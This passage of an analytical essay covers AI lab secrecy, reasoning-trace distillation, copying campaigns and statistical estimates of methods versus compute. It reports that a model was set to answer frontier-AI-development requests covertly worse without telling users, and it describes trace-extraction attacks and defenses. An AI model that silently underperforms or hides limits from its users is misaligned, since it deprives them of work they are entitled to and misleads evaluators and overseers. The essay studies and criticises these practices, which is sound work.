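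If they are right, secrecy does more to keep methods from the public than from competitors. Nolan reports that Zeki Data, a talent-tracking firm, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. These people may not take documents with them, but they know which ideas worked. Members of the public who rely on papers don't have access to that knowledge.

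Tighter publication rules may have encouraged some of them to leave. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. But the current and former staff Nolan interviewed attributed the departures to higher pay elsewhere, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, so it is hard to tell how much the publication rules contributed.

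### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic sold access to Claude Fable 5 but limited its usefulness for building competing models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use at launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 differs in having additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on sensitive topics. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

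Anthropic described these three categories in its launch post, but described a fourth only in the 319-page system card. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording. The fourth category covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that prepare training data, spreading training across many chips, or designing the chips. For these requests, Anthropic would not notify users or switch them to an older model. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively.

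Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's prompt before the model processed it, using a steering vector to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it worked, or adjusting a small part of the model's weights through parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and each sent as many requests in total as the average customer, the limits would apply to 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, the limits would apply to 3%.

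Anthropic's stated reasons concerned safety and its terms of service. It wrote that it was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, and in particular about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* inferred that Anthropic had a commercial and geopolitical worry, that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. In the table of contents of its card, Anthropic called the first version of the limits "competitive use safeguards", which could mean that the aim was to protect the business, or only that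 the limits applied to uses that competed with Anthropic.

Anthropic originally introduced the limits by referring to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", but the revised paragraph on its reasons omits that phrase. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and that its capabilities were improving along the expected trend. The two statements are compatible, because a tool can speed up research without matching the people who use it. But a reader of only the summary would probably have been surprised that Anthropic thought the model useful enough to restrict. The restriction is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the company took internal acceleration seriously. A company can restrict a capability as a precaution, and Anthropic had filed confidentially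 to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch.

Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He argued that if the danger was faster AI development, the policy let the frontier advance and increased the imbalance of power.

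The critics objected both to the limits and to the fact that users couldn't see them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates frontier development, which the limits were aimed at, from other AI research, including safety research. It also points out that users who can't tell when a classifier has flagged them can't report its mistakes, and that such complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. It says some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether the limits would apply to their work. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

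Anthropic gave way on the second objection. By 11 June it had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for making the limits invisible: users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it takes time to make one robust enough. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which it said let it release the model quickly with few false positives.

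The technical part of this explanation is plausible. Many automated attacks on safeguards try thousands of prompts and keep those that don't trigger a refusal, and an answer that is only slightly worse gives them much less feedback. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if invisible limits are harder to defeat, Anthropic didn't use them for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. The company's emphasis on speed may be part of the answer, if its visible safeguards for cybersecurity were ready and those for AI development weren't.

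The limits matter for anyone who uses the public model to measure how good AI has become at AI research. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 5 100 research tasks, of which Mythos 5 would solve 60 and Opus 4.8 would solve 40. The classifier flags half the tasks, which are as hard as the rest. Fable 5 then solves 30 of the 50 unflagged tasks and 20 of the 50 flagged ones, so it scores 50%, although the underlying model could have scored 60%.

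Under the original policy, the evaluator would have recorded too low a score with no sign of a problem. With visible limits, the evaluator knows which tasks Opus 4.8 answered and can report the rest separately, which gives 60% in this example. That corrects the score only if the flagged tasks resemble the unflagged ones. If Fable 5 improved most at frontier development, the evaluator has set aside the tasks that would have shown it. Anyone who compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on flagged tasks will find no progress, because Opus 4.8 answered both times.

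This probably distorts few existing benchmarks. Anthropic designed the classifiers to leave most AI research alone, and many public tests use small tasks that don't resemble the training of a frontier model. But the classifiers aren't perfectly precise. After the change, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. Evaluators with special access can avoid the problem by testing the unrestricted model. METR did external testing for the system card, and Anthropic described METR's results as consistent with its own conclusion about automated research.

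### How much companies disclose

These four cases attracted attention because they were unusual or because someone complained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared companies more systematically. It scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed enough to satisfy each of 100 transparency indicators it defined, such as one for the size of their training data. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices. For six that they had to research themselves, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they gathered public information with help from AI agents and reviewed every item by hand.

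The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much the leading developers changed. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators substantially for 2025 and added companies, some of which scored poorly. The changes for individual companies were very uneven:

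| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Changes as small as Anthropic's and Google's could easily come from the new indicators. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had once shared. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

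Companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. The first two are parts of a training recipe or close to it. A company can release a model's weights, which lets anyone run it, without disclosing how it made the model, and releasing weights did not reliably go with openness about these subjects. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

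Training compute matters particularly for estimates of research speed. Suppose a company releases a model that would have taken six times its predecessor's compute to train with the old methods. If the company discloses that it doubled its compute, outsiders can infer that better methods account for the remaining factor of three. Without that disclosure they can't, and even with it they wouldn't know whether people or AI agents found the better methods.

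None of the 100 indicators covers that last question directly. A company could score 100 without revealing how much of its research is done by AI systems, or how long it used a model internally before release. OpenAI chose to publish figures on its own research automation in September 2026, but this would not have raised its score on the index.

### Which reason was decisive

Documents like these are good evidence of the reasons a company wanted to give, but much weaker evidence of which reason decided the matter. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details about GPT-4, and either might have been enough alone. Sutskever said in interviews which mattered more. Neither the o1 post nor Anthropic's explanation of the Fable 5 limits includes such a ranking.

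Companies also choose which reasons to give with an audience in mind. Most readers think better of a company that withholds a method to prevent harm than of one that withholds it to make money. OpenAI's admission that competition came first is therefore more believable than a claim that safety came first would be. But the admission may still have helped OpenAI with investors, who like to hear that a company has something worth copying.

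A company's later actions can be better evidence of its motives than its original explanation. Under pressure, Anthropic stopped hiding the Fable 5 limits and accepted more false positives, but it kept the limits, which evidently mattered more to it than hiding them did. If Anthropic was concerned only about developers with weak safeguards, one might expect it to exempt those whose safeguards matched its own, whereas if it was protecting its business, it would exempt no competitor. But the absence of exemptions wouldn't prove a commercial motive, because checking each customer's safeguards would be slow and difficult.

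The motive for withholding methods has little effect on how much outsiders can see today, but more on how long they will have to wait. A company that wants a head start can publish once its competitors have caught up, and DeepMind's embargo ends after six months. A company that fears misuse has reason to disclose less as its models become more capable, as Sutskever predicted in 2023.

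## Experiments: what a reasoning trace is worth to a competitor

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons but did not say what a competitor could gain from the traces. Several groups have since tested this by training student models on a teacher model's traces and comparing them with students that learned from summaries, from answers alone, or by trial and error.

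### How a student learns from a trace

A copier sends the teacher many questions, saves the responses, and fine-tunes the student to predict each response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity that this training minimises. For one response it is

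$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading everything before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable.

Suppose a question asks for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5, which is 1. A student that sees only the answer can reduce $L$ by giving "1" a higher probability after questions like this, but that doesn't help with $7^{101}$, where the remainder is 2. A trace would show that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 3, 1, and that 100 is a multiple of 4. A weak model can learn each of these steps, and the same method works for any power of 7. The answer alone provides about 2.3 bits of information, because it picks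 out one of five possible remainders, while the trace gives the student something to learn at every token.

Reinforcement learning provides much less feedback per attempt. The student writes its own solution, and an automatic check rewards it if the final answer is correct. A thousand-token solution may receive a single score that doesn't show which step failed. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, calls feedback on every token "dense supervision" and argues that it makes training much more compute-efficient.

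But even a convincing trace can teach a model the wrong shortcut. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a competition in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the reasoning of the same open model. Many of the top teams trained on traces, and the strongest guarded against this problem by checking that the steps worked. The winning team generated its traces with solvers, programs that work out puzzles step by step. Where such a program exists, a developer can produce good traces without copying anyone, so a rival's traces are worth most on problems that the developer can't yet solve.

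### Copying compared with trial and error

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 included a well-known early comparison of two ways to train the same model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One version learned by distillation, from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, and the other learned by large-scale reinforcement learning. The first solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 school mathematics competition, and the second solved 47.0%. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 62.1% and 55.0%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

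Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a range of smaller models on the same mathematics questions by each method, and reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Distilling first and then using reinforcement learning worked best. Their largest teacher had 14 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion, so the different ranking may partly reflect how much stronger R1 was than its student.

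Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did more to raise a model's accuracy on its first attempt, while distillation did more to raise the share of problems it could solve given many attempts. Suppose a student model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If each round of reinforcement learning allows 16 attempts, the student has a 1.6% chance of producing any correct solution to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 56%. Traces can therefore be valuable to a competitor even if the student trained on them isn't very good at first, and experiments that stop after distillation may be a poor guide to how well a copier would eventually do.

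### Full traces, summaries and answers

The DeepSeek comparison measured the value of R1's traces and answers together. To separate their effects, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (*Compress-Distill*, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large open models. They had other models shorten the traces while keeping the essential steps, then trained students on the full traces, the shortened traces, or the answers alone. The table gives the accuracy of three students after a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. The shortened traces used for these students averaged 14% of the original length.

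| Student | Answers only | Shortened traces | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 59.0% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% |

Full traces worked best in every comparison that Griot and colleagues ran. But shortened traces provided between 45% and 84% of the improvement that full traces gave over answers alone, so a company that replaces its traces with good summaries still gives away much of their value. A company's own summaries may leave out more than these did. But "answers only" often meant a single letter or number in this experiment, while a commercial model usually explains its answer, and a copier can learn from the explanation.

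OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much more skill at cyber tasks student models gain from a teacher's full traces than from what users normally see. Every student started from the same pretrained model, and the training tasks covered coding and defensive cybersecurity. The baseline students learned from the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools. The others had access to its exact traces.

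After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then trained the students further with some reinforcement learning, and the advantage mostly disappeared. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this compute was used while answering, not training.

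The length of the traces may explain this pattern. A student trained on long traces also writes long traces, and may hit the length limit before it reaches an answer. In the experiment by Griot and colleagues, students trained on full traces hit the limit on up to 15.4% of questions, while the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students trained on shortened traces hit it on at most about 1%. The extra steps can help when the limit is larger.

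OpenAI took its results to suggest that protecting traces can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it presented the study alongside its new measures for hiding traces. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment without the exact traces. The mixed result makes the study somewhat more believable, because a company looking only for a justification would have preferred results that clearly favored the exact traces.

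Javaheri and colleagues, who don't sell models, found an even smaller advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on either an open teacher's full traces or approximate traces based on summaries. The full traces gave better results after distillation, but the difference essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and shared their findings with the companies before publishing. Their students were tiny by industry standards and were tested only on mathematics.

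Exact traces therefore seem useful to a competitor, but often not much more useful than the summaries companies already provide. This is least certain for the richest competitors, who can afford to let a model work on a hard problem for a long time. That was the only setting in which OpenAI's students trained on exact traces kept their lead.

### Making traces less useful to copiers

Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden traces from commercial models, and the providers responded by strengthening their protections. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on average. The same kind of attack on GPT-6.2 Astra worked 0.2% of the time. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reports a fall from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures measure how well OpenAI hides its exact traces,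 not how much a student model can learn from the summaries.

Another approach is to show users a trace but make it worse for training. Antidistillation sampling does this by altering the teacher's choice of words. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, students did worse after distillation but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. The highest strength did lasting damage to students, but only because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product, since every honest user would get worse answers.

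Ma and colleagues' method avoids this loss. After the teacher has solved a problem, another model rewrites the trace so that it still makes sense and reaches the same answer but is less useful for training. This cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The damage was greater for more capable students, which is encouraging for a company worried about strong competitors. But the main tests used fine-tuning alone, and reinforcement learning might undo the damage. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) is another reason for caution, because students that concentrated on the most valuable examples recovered substantially more from defended models than ordinary tests suggested.

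Honest users also need more from a trace than a correct final answer. An engineer may read one to find the step where an agent misunderstood its instructions, and a rewritten trace might omit that step. A rewritten trace could also mislead researchers who study how a model solves problems, because they might mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. If the company showed no trace, they would at least know they lacked the evidence.

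Hiding traces altogether has a similar drawback. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users need the hidden text to supervise agents. He accepts that traces aren't completely reliable but argues that they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong, sometimes before it does something destructive.

Removing information from the answers would be more effective against copying but would also hurt users more. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, whose steps a competitor could train on but a mathematician who asked for the proof also needs. They consider restrictions on particular topics more sensible, and cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards had foiled a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that field. They also recommend looking for patterns across many requests,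 since a single request from a copier can look just like one from a researcher.

### The alleged copying campaigns

American developers say that competitors are copying their models on a large scale. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* give these figures from the companies' reports:

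| Company reporting | Alleged copier | What the company says it found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude |
| Google, 2026 | Not named | More than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
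| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, for a core part | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users in two days in July |

The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and writes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as many, or closer to one order of magnitude.

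The campaign OpenAI reported looks much smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity as "consistent with" unauthorised distillation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked a cluster of more than 15,000 users to related activity but wasn't sure whether one group was behind it all. OpenAI said the requests hadn't necessarily succeeded, and gave no success rate. Even if all 16,000 requests had produced a full trace, that would be about 6% of the number of traces Griot and colleagues collected from one teacher.

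The companies' logs may be good evidence that somebody tried to extract traces, but the public can't inspect the logs. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also say that six Chinese companies have engaged in illicit distillation for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

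The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports a 90-question test in which independent researchers gave open models the opening words of reasoning traces from closed ones. For some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an American open model, did not show this similarity to Claude, which makes it less likely that all reasoning models write alike. But the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could, for instance, have picked up the style from Claude's outputs on public websites.

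It is even harder to say how much copying has helped. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* notes that the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS mainly argues that well-run companies in a fierce market wouldn't invest so heavily in copying if it didn't help. That is reasonable evidence that the companies expect a benefit, but it does little to show how large the benefit is.

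### Sharing warnings, and the case for distillation

The three American companies exchange information about suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share. Another gap, according to CNAS, is that xAI wasn't a member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls traces a prime target for copiers, but acknowledges that each copying method it lists also has harmless uses. For example, someone who asks a model to criticise a chain of reasoning may be checking homework or collecting training data.

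Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models openly, used it in developing Olmo 3. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has released many open models, defended distillation as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", according to The Indian Express, and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. This is a strong defence of learning from models whose owners permit it, but it doesn't justify using fraudulent accounts to get around a company's terms. A broad restriction aimed at such accounts could still affect legitimate developers.

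The companies' safety argument is that a copy can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) offer some indirect support in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained an American open model on the outputs of a heavily censored DeepSeek model. The American model got better at financial reasoning but did not become more censored. If a teacher's restrictions on political topics don't carry over, its restrictions on cyberattacks might not either. But their company, CTGT, builds models of this kind, and the study covered only one specialised field. They also found that a model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one trained on the DeepSeek model's outputs, so improvement after distillation doesn't prove that the student needed a better model to learn from.

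### Copying behaviour without learning the recipe

A trace records what a model does with a problem, but not how the developer trained it to do that. A competitor with a million traces still wouldn't know which problems the developer used in reinforcement learning or how it rewarded partial success. Wei, Yu and colleagues at Google (2026) observe in *How the community trained Gemma to "Think" with Tunix and TPUs* that leading models can produce explicit traces, but that developers often don't disclose how they trained this ability. Google ran a public competition to find recipes for small models, which attracted more than 300 high-quality entries. Outsiders can evidently find workable recipes, but doing so doesn't tell them which ones the leading companies use.

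A leader keeps its lead for longer if a rival copies only its traces, because they raise the rival's level once, while learning the recipe raises its rate of progress. Suppose a leading company improves by 10 points a year on some scale of capability, while a rival improves by 6 and is 12 points behind. Training on the leader's traces gains the rival 8 points, which cuts the gap to 4, but after two years the gap is back to 12. If the rival had instead learned the leader's recipe and had the compute to use it, it could also have improved by 10 points a year, and the gap would have stopped growing.

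The rival can repeat the copying whenever the leader releases a new model, so it may stay close behind for years. Copying can also speed up the rival's own progress if the copied skill is AI research, because the student model can then help develop the next one. Some traces would also reveal parts of a recipe directly. When an agent inside a company edits the code for a training run, its trace may include details of the data and settings. Those traces are more sensitive than traces from customers' questions, and a company would have good reason to hide them even if summaries gave rivals most of the value of ordinary traces.

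These traces would also reveal the most about how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose an agent finds a change to a training run that saves 10% of the compute. Its trace might show that it remembered the change from a published paper, and so applied a known idea quickly. It might show that the agent tried forty variants and kept the best, which suggests that further progress depends on having compute for more trials. Or it might show that the agent compared two failed runs, worked out what went wrong and predicted the solution, which would be much better evidence of research judgement. Someone who sees only the 10% saving could mistake one of these for another.

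Judging how a model works takes far fewer traces than copying one on the scale of these experiments. Griot and colleagues used hundreds of thousands, but a reader could learn a good deal from a few dozen traces of research tasks, with commercially sensitive details removed. Someone outside the company would have to choose the sample for it to be fair evidence, because the company could leave out the failures.

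## Statistics: what published models and discoveries reveal

Outsiders who can't read a company's traces or recipes can still test the models it releases. If two companies use the same training compute and one gets a much better model, something other than compute must explain the difference, possibly a secret method. Researchers have made this comparison across hundreds of models. Others have searched public records of discoveries for changes of pace, which a speed-up in research should produce.

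### How far methods set companies apart

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

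Here $y_i$ is a model's score as a fraction, and $c_i$ is its training compute, which they calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models from one period, $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from one developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which, unlike a percentage, has no upper limit.

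In the fitted equation, multiplying compute by 10 adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. A term that adds $d$ to the log-odds is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by $10^{d/0.79}$. With compute and developer held fixed, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, so general progress in methods was worth as much as multiplying compute by about 7.5.

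By the same conversion, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

The compute behind the best models grew by far more than even these large factors. The table breaks down two changes in log-odds. One is the improvement from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the change from an early model that scored about 15% to a much smaller, later one that scored slightly higher.

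| Source of the change | Best model | Small model scoring about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone would have improved the score by more than the actual gain. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Major developers eventually needed only a fiftieth as much compute to reach a score of 15%, and proprietary and shared methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

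The developer term measures how much companies differ, though, not how much they hide. If five leading companies each discovered the same trick and kept it secret, their models would all improve and the gain would count as shared progress. The term can also include gains from training on the output of another company's model, since Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's technique. Microsoft's high score may partly reflect such gains. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of the gains from synthetic data, which is training text that other models generate.

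The estimates are also least precise for the most secretive companies. OpenAI's estimated advantage over a small developer is equivalent to having about ten times the compute, but a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fifth to more than 500 times. Anthropic and xAI have similarly wide intervals. Most of these companies' models in the sample are large, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the company from the effect of size. In a regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficients imply that OpenAI got about 30 times as much from its compute as Meta did. That sample is small, but the result makes the case against important secrets at the frontier weaker than it appears from the 80–90% figure.

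The study is also too old to show what AI agents have contributed. It ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

### How far open models lag

Secret methods give a company a lasting lead only if its competitors can't catch up. Epoch AI has estimated how quickly competitors catch up by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it used its index of many benchmarks to find the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

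The lag is four months if an open model counts as having caught up once it might plausibly be as good, and six months if its score has to be higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. On the stricter test, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on the day of its release.

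The lag seems longer in narrower fields. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model trailed by 6–7 months in cyber skills in October 2026, and open models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly.

These are short delays for companies with so much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Companies can evidently reproduce some breakthroughs soon after learning that they are possible.

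Ho still doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they knew the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments. He thinks training on the outputs of the leaders' models helps more, and guesses that it shrinks the gap severalfold. A short lag may therefore mean that competitors have copied a model's skills without learning how to build one.

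The true lag is probably longer than Epoch's estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading companies sometimes withhold their best models, partly for competitive reasons. If a company began using its models internally for six months before release instead of two, the lag between released models could stay at four months while the lag behind the company's internal models grew from six months to ten.

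### When compute is secret too

Comparing models' efficiency requires knowing their training compute, which closed developers have mostly stopped publishing. Epoch's database gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has an estimate for GPT-5, labeled "Speculative".

In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a "Confident" figure has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-5, $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is "Speculative", so the interval runs from about $2 \times 10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{27}$. An outsider could not detect a secret threefold gain in a company's efficiency from a figure this uncertain.

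Mertens and colleagues took the size and training data of many leading closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. They put GPT-4.5's compute at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which is eight times Epoch's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, which came out months later. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as they assumed, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points of improvement in the table instead of 2.9. (This calculation keeps the fitted equation unchanged, although correcting the data would change it somewhat.) Compute would still be the main cause, but some of the improvement could come from better methods, which the original estimate leaves no room for.

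Some compute estimates hide the efficiency gains that researchers want to measure. When Epoch AI knows little about how a company trained a model, it may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. According to its list of the largest models, Epoch combined this method with known hardware details for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a company trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations and a secret method that doubles its efficiency, the model will score as if the company had used $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and an outsider will estimate roughly that number. A regression will then attribute the gain to extra compute, and the company will look no more efficient than any other. Epoch warns researchers to exclude such estimates when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

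Other errors are less predictable. If outsiders overestimate how much compute a company used, its methods look less efficient than they are, and if they underestimate it, its methods look more efficient. Ho thinks the missing data is the biggest reason that estimates of progress in AI software are so uncertain. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Some of these studies, including one of his, assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Ho calls this assumption clearly false and says it might have made his study's estimate up to nine times too fast.

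### Looking for a change of pace

Researchers can look for a speedup in public discoveries without the missing compute figures. Companies and researchers often announce that AI helped them solve a problem, but METR (2026) notes that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR instead collected every public series of discoveries they could find and checked whether progress had sped up, regardless of who got the credit. They marked January 2026 as the point from which AI's effects might become visible.

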